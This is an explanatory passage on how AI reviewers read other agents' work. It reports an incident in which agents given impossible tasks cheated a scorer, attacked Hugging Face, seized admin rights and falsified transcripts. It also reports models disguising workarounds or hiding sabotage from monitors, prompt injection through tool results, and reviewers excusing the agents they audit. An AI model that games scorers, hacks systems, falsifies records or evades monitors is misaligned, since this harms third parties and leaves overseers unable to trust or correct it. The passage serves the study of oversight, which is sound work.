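The researchers therefore looked separately at AIME problems that a weaker model couldn't solve alone but did solve after reading part of a trace that hadn't yet stated the answer. They found 494 such cases. In about half, the trace mainly supplied an approach, such as a way to set up the problem. In most of the others, it supplied intermediate results. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked. Part of a trace can therefore help a weaker model succeed, at least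 on short problems with a single answer.

The other two sets of problems showed different patterns. On MMLU-Pro, models that had to answer immediately were often right before the trace gave the answer, probably because they already knew the subject. On ZebraLogic, these models usually needed most of the solution. When they first answered correctly, the trace had stated 83% of the solution's parts on average, compared with 38% for models that could continue reasoning.

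Li and Goyal (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They gave open models the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning on problems that the open models could solve at most once in eight attempts. None of ten models solved more than 9.2% of the hard mathematics problems they had in common. The best model solved 35.0% of its own set of hard problems, but some of the partial reasoning already contained the answer. Models sometimes rejected a correct answer they had been given.

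The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues included problems that the weaker models could sometimes solve, and found near-perfect transfer with complete traces. Li and Goyal chose problems that were almost out of reach and withheld the end of the reasoning. A partial solution from another source may help mainly when a model is already close to solving the problem.

Li and Goyal also tested whether models recover from misleading reasoning. They took problems that a model had solved, cut off its reasoning partway, inserted a passage of its reasoning about a different problem, and let the model continue. On problems that all 15 models could normally solve every time, the models recovered in an average of 74.9% of mathematics cases and 59.1% of coding cases.

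Strong models weren't reliably better at recovering. AM-Thinking-32B had the best ordinary mathematics score, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. These models are small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the leading ones. But they are a reason to directly test how a model handles inherited work, since its ordinary scores may not predict this.

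Training can change this ability. Small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's reasoning also recovered poorly, although the training examples contained only correct solutions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers, then raised their recovery by 15 to 29 points. Li and Goyal suggest that it helped because it also exposed the models to failed attempts.

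Interruptions were most harmful at the start of the reasoning, before the model had restated the question. When the researchers kept the model's opening paragraph, all but two models recovered in more than 83.5% of cases. A second agent might likewise benefit from restating the user's request before it reads the first agent's work. But a passage about an unrelated problem is easier to recognise as a mistake than a plausible but wrong theory about the right problem, such as the claim that the failure comes from `discount.py`.

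## Using AI readers to investigate the Hugging Face incident

In most of the cases so far, the second agent read one transcript. A company that runs thousands of agents may need to know what happened across all of them, but nobody can read every transcript, and the evidence for one fault may be spread over many runs. In August 2026, three outside researchers had this problem with more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI, and they delegated most of the reading to AI agents.

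### Searching many transcripts with Docent

Transluce, a research group that studies the behaviour of AI systems, built a tool called Docent for this kind of work. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to find broken tasks, faults in the harness, unexpected behaviour and an agent's weaknesses.

Early on, Transluce used Docent to examine agents' work on InterCode, a benchmark that researchers often use to assess the cybersecurity risks of AI. It found that agents were calling software packages that the test environment didn't contain. When Transluce added the packages, the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved rose from 68.6% to 78%. The old score had therefore understated GPT-4o's hacking ability.

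A second agent that read only one of these failed runs might have blamed the first agent for calling a missing package. But the same error appeared in many runs, which suggests the problem was in the environment, and adding the packages tested that explanation.

Docent can also group similar failures and use a model as a judge to count how often a behaviour occurs. Experts can label some transcripts to guide the judge. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) argues that answering a question such as why a new harness performs worse requires both counting and close reading. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a version that developers can call from Claude Code or Cursor. This version produces a report that cites every run behind each claim. A person can open the cited transcripts to check a claim, but the citations won't show relevant runs that the AI reader missed.

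### The incident and the evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity skills. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but it accidentally gave many of them impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

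This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board. The copy held 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments, which made up more than 70,000 distinct messages and files.

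Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed their own subagents. OpenAI provided the API credits, worth about $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. It also raised the investigators' rate limit for the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit.

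### How the AI agents classified the transcripts

The investigators ran twelve searches, which they call classifier sweeps, over the full set of transcripts. Each sweep looked for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or trying to deceive people. It worked like this:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in pieces that fit in its context window. For each piece, it listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
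2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It returned to some of the transcripts for context, or sent a subagent to read a whole one.
3. The analysis agent wrote up how common and how important the behaviour was, with the most notable cases.
4. The investigators read some of these write-ups and checked selected passages themselves.

The results depend on how broadly tampering is defined. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, came to around 50%. The investigators think the 20% figure is too low because the classifier applied its instructions narrowly.

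Results also depend on how many real cases the AI reader misses and how many false alarms it raises. In one sweep of about 1,300 transcripts, the reader looked for agents that tried to warn a human about what was happening. It found three to six that briefly considered doing so and none that did. Even if it caught only half the cases, at most about 12 agents considered it, so the conclusion that such thoughts were rare is fairly safe. It is less safe to conclude that no agent warned anyone, because one missed case would make that false.

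Messages from the board needed a separate method because they were short, full of invented abbreviations and hard to understand on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol went through the transcripts again, piece by piece. From each piece, it picked out up to five important messages that the agent wrote and ten that it read, and summarized what they meant in context. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted the messages by project.

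This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, well above the number on the board. Some were duplicates, but the investigators suspect that more of the excess came from messages that agents had tried and failed to post, which appear in the transcripts but not on the board.

The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. They chose some passages at random and OpenAI researchers pointed out others, but the analysis agents flagged most of them. The investigators were therefore least likely to check what those agents had overlooked.

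The analysis agents also wrote more than a thousand pages, which gave the investigators another large set of documents to read. For three of the twelve sweeps, they had little time to read the results from the full dataset. Two of these sweeps covered large joint projects and how agents organised themselves into teams, both central to the incident.

### Checking for missing transcripts

Reading every available transcript carefully doesn't help if the important ones are missing. To estimate how complete their set of transcripts was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that posted each one.

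| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of relevant activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the analysis agent traced only three of them to their authors. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and traced six. The low count was therefore partly due to missing transcripts and partly because the agent overlooked messages in the transcripts it had. OpenAI also traced a larger sample of about 300 messages about the attack, which led to the estimate of 30%.

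On the third visit, the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 new messages and a likely or certain author for six more, leaving one unexplained. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.) The investigators conclude that the agents in their dataset produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly too strong, because with one unexplained message in a sample of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval starts just below 95%.

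The transcripts covered less activity than this because many had gaps. Some ended early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's environment reset to an earlier state. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that had lost its memory in such a reset. When it later saw them on the board, it reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Neither the agent nor anyone reading its transcript could have learned about them without the board.

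Because the check starts from the main message board, it can't find agents that communicated only through other channels. The investigators' other searches suggested that those channels carried a small share of the communication.

They also had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts didn't record when each action happened. Agents sometimes saw the real time in a tool's output. If an agent saw time T₁ at entry i and time T₂ at entry j, the estimated time of an entry k between them is

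T = T₁ + (T₂ − T₁) × (k − i) / (j − i)

To test this, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy in stretches that have none. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

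### How a fuller dataset changed the account

The first 285 transcripts were a small sample, and a biased one because OpenAI had assembled them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's infrastructure. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

With the new set, the investigators could now match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and follow a project from the first proposal to its results. They learned that the attack had grown out of a larger effort to fool the scorer, and that one agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

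In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra said that before the third visit the investigators knew the agents gave themselves names and told one another to hold or go ahead. They couldn't tell whether this coordination achieved anything or was "some sort of weird play-acting". They also thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the one handing out the assignments.

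The investigation could easily have ended with incomplete data. In early August, the investigators offered to accept what they had if they could describe its limits, and OpenAI agreed because assembling the rest would take considerable time. OpenAI provided the larger set only after the tracing exercise had shown how much was missing. Without that set, a careful report could have quoted the transcripts accurately and still missed the main purpose of the agents' work.

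### What the AI readers got wrong

Earlier sections showed that a second agent often names the wrong step in a single failed run. The AI readers here had to make sense of hundreds of runs that affected one another, and Wijk and colleagues describe several kinds of error:

- **Missing data:** an analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
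- **Invented findings:** another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- **Unreliable categories:** the classifier could not reliably separate messages about altering transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer directly. The investigators merged the two categories instead of publishing a distinction they didn't trust.
- **Weak claims from open-ended searches:** many of the claims from an agent told to look for anything interesting did not survive checking, although it did find some real conflicts between agents.

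The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh because the agent had approval from the message board, even though the board consisted of other agents in the same scheme.

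This resembles the anchoring that Ganz and colleagues suspected in their handoff experiments. A second opinion helps less when it comes from the same model with the same tendency, as it did here.

Better prompts reduced some of the errors. The investigators still think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them. But no human team could have covered this material in six days, so the realistic alternative to using AI readers was to leave most of it unread.

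Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" in a post on X. He wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were investigating, but that didn't make them good at explaining what those agents had done. One reason is that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and it might have trouble getting useful work out of its own subagents.

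The investigators tried to check the most important claims by hand, and asked the analysis agents to present their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge. Greenblatt believes this gave them the overall story and a fairly good picture of how the agents involved in the incident reasoned about some important topics, such as whether they knew their behaviour was unwanted.

He also believes that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than improvements in AI readers can compensate. One investigation can't establish this trend, but he names several things that made this case easier than later ones may be. For example, the agents reasoned in ordinary language, and the investigators had no strong reason to expect their AI readers to sabotage the work.

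The AI readers could probably have hidden things from the investigators. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a reader and one of the two models involved in the incident, and Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the method was "completely not robust" to a reader that avoided reporting the worst behaviour. The investigators saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Readers from a different company would have had no connection to the incident, though they could still have made mistakes.

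In *Digital pantograph*, the writer Robin Sloan objects that a model reading documents to answer a list of questions returns only those answers, whereas a person also comes away with new questions. This objection applies even if the model reports honestly. The investigation partly supports him. The first sweep for deception missed that agents had altered some of the transcripts. The investigators discovered this only by following up on the sweep's results, and then designed a new sweep to look for alterations. AI readers did much of that follow-up, so delegated reading can lead to new questions, but it took several rounds and people willing to change the plan.

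### Transcripts as evidence

The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they can't rule it out, because a successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript. Their search for altered transcripts also missed several cases they knew about from other work, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

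The agents did this because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. They seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which made the falsified passages much easier to recognise. An investigator with only the recorded actions and results would have had a harder job.

A transcript therefore needs checking against records that come from a separate source and that the agent can't change. Storing the transcript where the agent can't edit it isn't enough, because a protected log can still contain false information that the agent wrote to it.

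Wijk and colleagues had a few such records. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. The 20 exact times came from OpenAI's systems. The message board was useful for finding gaps but less independent, because the agents wrote to it. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that ran the board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. The investigators think agents are unlikely to have changed the board in any way that matters, but they can't rule it out.

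The same rule applies to ordinary debugging, where a transcript is more likely to have a gap or a mistaken claim than a deliberate forgery. The second record can be a fresh test run on a clean copy of the files, or the trusted receipts in Deng and colleagues' system.

Checking every step this way would take about as long as redoing the work, so it makes more sense to check only the few results the diagnosis depends on. For instance, if a second agent blames `discount.py` because of one line of test output, that line is the one to reproduce.

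### Limits on access and publication

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigation didn't cover either of these, nor did it cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

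The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they had to request each dataset. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as open and helpful. They took no payment apart from the free API credits.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version included more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it, but outside readers cannot verify this.

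OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues admit that concern about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is a reason to treat the report's gentler phrasing with some caution, though not to doubt its figures.

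The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could not replay an agent's run from the moment before it joined the attack. They think the impossible tasks were an important cause, and OpenAI has described another impossible task, in biology, where an agent also broke out of its environment and cheated. But Cotra said they would have to rerun the whole setup with other kinds of impossible tasks to find out whether the tasks' hacking theme also mattered.

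## How much of the transcript a reviewer should see

The AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation tended to excuse the agents whose transcripts they read. A developer might avoid this by giving the second agent only the task and the finished work. But the second agent would then have to guess why the first made its choices, and it might mistake a deliberate choice for an error. Companies that build coding agents use both reviewers that see the transcript and reviewers that don't, sometimes in the same product.

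### The argument for sharing everything

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues for passing on whole transcripts. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) tells developers to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". In his example, an agent splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One misunderstands its part and draws a background that looks like Super Mario, while the other makes a bird that moves wrongly.

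Yan argues that sending each subagent the original request wouldn't be enough. The user may have clarified the request over several messages, and the main agent may have learned something from its tools before it divided the work.

Yan added that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that writes a function also chooses a style and a way to handle unusual inputs, often without saying so, and another agent may choose differently. Sharing full transcripts can't prevent this when two agents work at the same time, since neither can see what the other is doing. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that works through the steps in order.

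Yan's argument is about agents that write parts of the same product. A reviewer that only reports faults can't make conflicting edits, so most of the danger Yan describes doesn't arise.

### Cognition's reviewer starts without the transcript

Ten months later, Cognition was doing the opposite with its code reviewer, Devin Review. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Devin Review works best when it shares no context with the Devin session that wrote the code. It starts from the diff and looks up whatever else it needs in the project. It finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes.

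Yan offers two main explanations. The reviewer doesn't see the user's instructions, so it can object to something the user wrongly asked for, such as an insecure design. It also has much less to read. After hours of work, the coding agent's context is full of old commands and abandoned ideas, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows.

These explanations are plausible, but Yan gives no figures for the same reviewer with the transcript and no count of false alarms. He also says the system often goes through several rounds and finds new bugs each time, so a single review misses some. Even if the fresh reviewer is better, the reason could be the shorter text or the absence of the coding agent's explanations. Cognition could test which it is by replacing the transcript with an equally long but irrelevant text.

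A reviewer can also miss problems if it doesn't see the user's instructions. In the invented run, the diff shows only that the agent replaced an outdated function in `discount.py`. That change is correct, so a reviewer that sees only the diff would probably approve it. A reviewer that knows the task can run all twelve tests and see the order total test fail. One that reads the transcript can find the problem without running anything, because the agent saw that test fail at step 1 and reran only four others at step 4.

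Cognition's system brings the history back after the review, when Devin compares the reviewer's findings with the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions. Devin then sets aside findings that are out of scope or go against what the user wanted. Yan considers this filtering essential to stop the two agents from looping. It also means that the agent under review decides which criticisms to accept.

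In another arrangement Yan describes, a cheaper model can consult a stronger one in the middle of a task, which he calls a "smart friend". The stronger model gets a fork of the full context, because the cheaper model may not be able to identify which parts matter. For the same reason, Yan suggests that the cheaper model send a broad question, such as what it should do next.

Even a complete transcript can lack the necessary evidence. If the cheaper model never opened an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file and ask again, but by default advisers often make up a theory instead. Yan says the arrangement worked well between leading models from different companies but poorly with Cognition's own SWE-1.5, which was too weak to ask for help at the right times or to ask the right questions.

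An adviser therefore has to know what the first agent has tried, while a reviewer looking for bugs can start from the code. Cognition hasn't settled on fresh context for every kind of review, though. In a January 2026 post about recording which code came from AI, it expressed strong interest in review tools that show the "full development context" (Cognition, 2026).

### Anthropic's separate evaluator

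Anthropic adopted a similar division of labour to address a different problem. In an engineering post about agents that build whole applications, it reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem is worst in matters of taste, such as visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good.

Its solution was to give the judging to a separate agent:

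1. Before any coding, the builder proposes what it will make and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. For one part of a game-making program, a level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria.
2. The builder writes the code.
3. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser and uses it as a customer would. It also checks the database and the program's interfaces.
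4. The evaluator grades the work on several scales. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the work goes back to the builder with an account of what went wrong.

The agreed criteria state what the builder was trying to do, which is much of what a reviewer would otherwise need the transcript for. They were set before the work began, so the builder can't adjust them to fit what it made.

Separation alone didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs it found faults, argued that they didn't matter, and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds its grading seemed reasonable, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

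In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built the game-making program once alone and once with the full system. The solo run's game didn't respond to the controls, while the full system's game was playable. But the full system cost over 20 times as much and included a planning agent that expanded the request into 16 features, so this single pair of runs can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

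In a later run with a newer model, the builder made a music production program and tested its own work. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't record anything. Anthropic now treats the evaluator as optional. With Claude Opus 4.6, it was unnecessary for tasks the model handled reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones.

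### Access to the project

A reviewer without the transcript still needs context, and the most useful context may come from the project itself. OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its Codex models and found that giving it access to the whole repository and the ability to run code improved both recall (the share of real bugs it finds) and precision (the share of its reports that are correct).

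Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, likewise reports that giving the reviewer repository-wide context works much better than giving it the diff alone. The reviewer checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. Those reactions are weak evidence about the bugs it misses, since developers can react only to the warnings they see.

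OpenHands uses both the code change and the transcript as evidence. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes an agent that reads a change's diff, title and description, then runs the software to test the changed behaviour. It reports the commands it ran and their output, and lists anything it couldn't verify. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) presents a critic that judges the coding agent's entire transcript. OpenHands plans a second layer to look for faults in the code itself.

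Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026) reports that automatic rounds of review and repair left far fewer bugs in the company's code changes but massively increased token use. In another post, Cognition acknowledges that a clean review often isn't enough and that engineers want to see the change tested from end to end.

### Reasoning and actions as evidence

None of these accounts varies what the reviewer sees within the transcript while holding the rest fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does, using a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model performs a task, and a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what it did. The reviewer sees one of three versions of the record:

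| Version | What the reviewer reads besides the task | Score for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The reasoning trace | Lower at most lengths |
| Actions only | Tool calls, tool results and final output | Higher |
| Everything | Reasoning, tool calls and results | Lower at most lengths |

The questions have known answers and come in three types. OpenAI may add a hint to the task and ask whether it influenced the answer, ask which steps the model took to solve a problem, or ask whether the result has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding test.

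The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the reviewer detects by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A reviewer that detects 90% of real cases and clears 80% of the others scores

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

A reviewer that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nobody.

Reviewers that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and scores generally rose as the reasoning grew longer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that can pass text through the same layers several times, and also found that actions alone gave a reviewer much less information. In several examples from one small model, extra passes shortened the final answer, which no longer mentioned the hint it relied on, although the reasoning still did. Young found a similar gap between reasoning and answers in ordinary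 models.

This is good evidence for keeping the reasoning in the transcript when the reviewer needs to know why an agent did something. It is weaker evidence for keeping it in code review, because a reviewer can often show that a program is broken by running it. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive acts can be caught from actions alone, but notes that a reviewer who sees only actions often can't tell an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance.

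The results also assume access to the full reasoning. A developer who reviews a transcript from a hosted model usually has at most a summary of that reasoning, so the advantage could be smaller in practice.

### When the reasoning becomes less informative

Astra's lower scores show that the value of the reasoning can vary between models. OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence a reviewer needs and is sometimes empty. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length.

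In one test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, an improvement that a reviewer reading only the reasoning would have missed.

Astra also has less need to write its reasoning down. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

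Astra can also control its reasoning more easily. In one set of tests, a model is told to follow a rule while it reasons, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage its own systems in a simulation and hide the sabotage, reviewers that saw the actions did significantly better than reviewers that saw only the reasoning. In the ordinary tests, reviewers that saw only the reasoning did better. Reasoning is more informative than actions when an agent writes it without a reviewer in mind, but actions are harder to disguise.

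OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the evasion findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade, and that overall, Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still concludes that it needs ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how well a reviewer does when it sees only an agent's actions, only its reasoning, or both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish such comparisons, but they use different tasks and measures, so outsiders can't easily compare the companies. A shrinking gap between results with and without the reasoning could mean either that the reasoning has become less useful or that reviewers have become better at reading actions.

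### Reviewing the same model's work

Yan and Anthropic disagree about how far a model favours its own work. Yan argues that two sessions of one model aren't biased towards each other the way people are towards their own work, because the sessions have no egos and each depends on its context. He accepts that training could give them a shared bias but assumes that good training keeps it small. Anthropic found that an evaluator still tends to be generous towards text from language models when another session wrote it.

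Cognition's figure of two bugs per change shows that a model can find faults in its own work, but not that it judges that work strictly enough, because the figure leaves out the bugs it missed. OpenAI's code reviewer is also part of the same model as the agent that writes the code, and its approval ratings have the same limitation.

In *ReplayRCA*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash intervened in every failing run, although it had produced most of them itself. Any leniency towards its own work evidently didn't stop it from intervening, but supervisors from other model families intervened nearly as often, so the test could not have shown much difference between them.

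The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the reviewer. Yan says pairing Claude with GPT produced real gains in the hardest cases, though he gives no figures and attributes the gains to the models' different strengths. In the Hugging Face investigation, a second reader using the same model was more lenient than the first.

Measuring self-preference requires two models that each review both models' work. Let m(A, B) be the share of known faults in B's work that reviewer A misses. Then

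combined self-preference = [m(A, A) − m(A, B)] − [m(B, A) − m(B, B)]

Suppose model A misses 40% of the faults in its own work and 25% of those in model B's, while B misses 30% of A's and 25% of its own. A's miss rate is 15 points higher on its own work than on B's, but A's faults may be harder to find. B's miss rate is also 5 points higher on A's work, and subtracting those 5 points leaves 10 for the two models' combined leniency towards their own work. Replacing the reviewer and counting the extra bugs found would mix this leniency with the new model's skill.

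As a remedy, Anthropic kept the same model and gave it stricter instructions. The engineer found this much easier than making the builder critical of itself, but he doesn't report the rates of missed faults before and after the change.

### Losing track in a long transcript

A longer transcript gives a reviewer more evidence but can also confuse it. OpenAI describes two cases in which a reviewer wrongly cleared GPT-5.6 Sol because long reasoning had confused the reviewer about details such as whether the user gave approval before or after the model ran some code. However, OpenAI reports these cases under the actions-only version, in which the reviewer shouldn't have seen the reasoning, so this explanation may be incomplete.

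Extra material can also lead to false accusations. In some coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried a shortcut and later removed it, and the reviewer treated the abandoned attempt as evidence of cheating. A reviewer that saw only the final code wouldn't have made this mistake.

In the Who&When experiments, reading the transcript in sections made GPT-4o better at finding the faulty step in long runs but worse at naming the responsible agent, a task that depends on comparing distant parts of a run.

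Answering the question about approval requires such a comparison because the approval and the command may be in different sections. A developer could have the reviewer report the step number of each event and let a program check which came first. This would catch a mistake about the order, but not an event the reviewer overlooked.

### Explanations and planted instructions

Davies and Bearman warn that an agent's biased reasoning may sway a reviewer even when the agent does not intend to deceive anyone, and they want companies to test for this. In a mild example, when Astra worked around a restriction in a coding task, it often described the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way past the restriction. The reviewer missed more of Astra's cases, partly because of this wording.

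A reviewer can be misled even when it sees the whole transcript. In one of the evaluations where Astra was told to hide what it was doing, it described a forbidden change as a permitted test, and a reviewer with the full transcript accepted that description.

Tool results carry a separate risk because they can include text written by strangers. A web page that the first agent opened may contain instructions for any AI that reads it, and the reviewer will see them in the transcript. Training can make models more resistant. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. These figures are for agents at work, though, and a reviewer reading an old transcript may behave differently.

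Another remedy is to remove the risky text. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's messages and all tool output. A quick check lets most actions through, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used this mode by default since 14 August 2026.

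Explanations can't mislead the classifier and instructions on web pages can't steer it, because it sees neither, although an agent could still put a misleading description inside a tool call. This restricted view suits decisions about whether an action is allowed, but it would work poorly for debugging. In the invented run, it would remove the line "expected 90, got 100", which a reviewer needs to find the bug. The safest way to get that line is to rerun the test.
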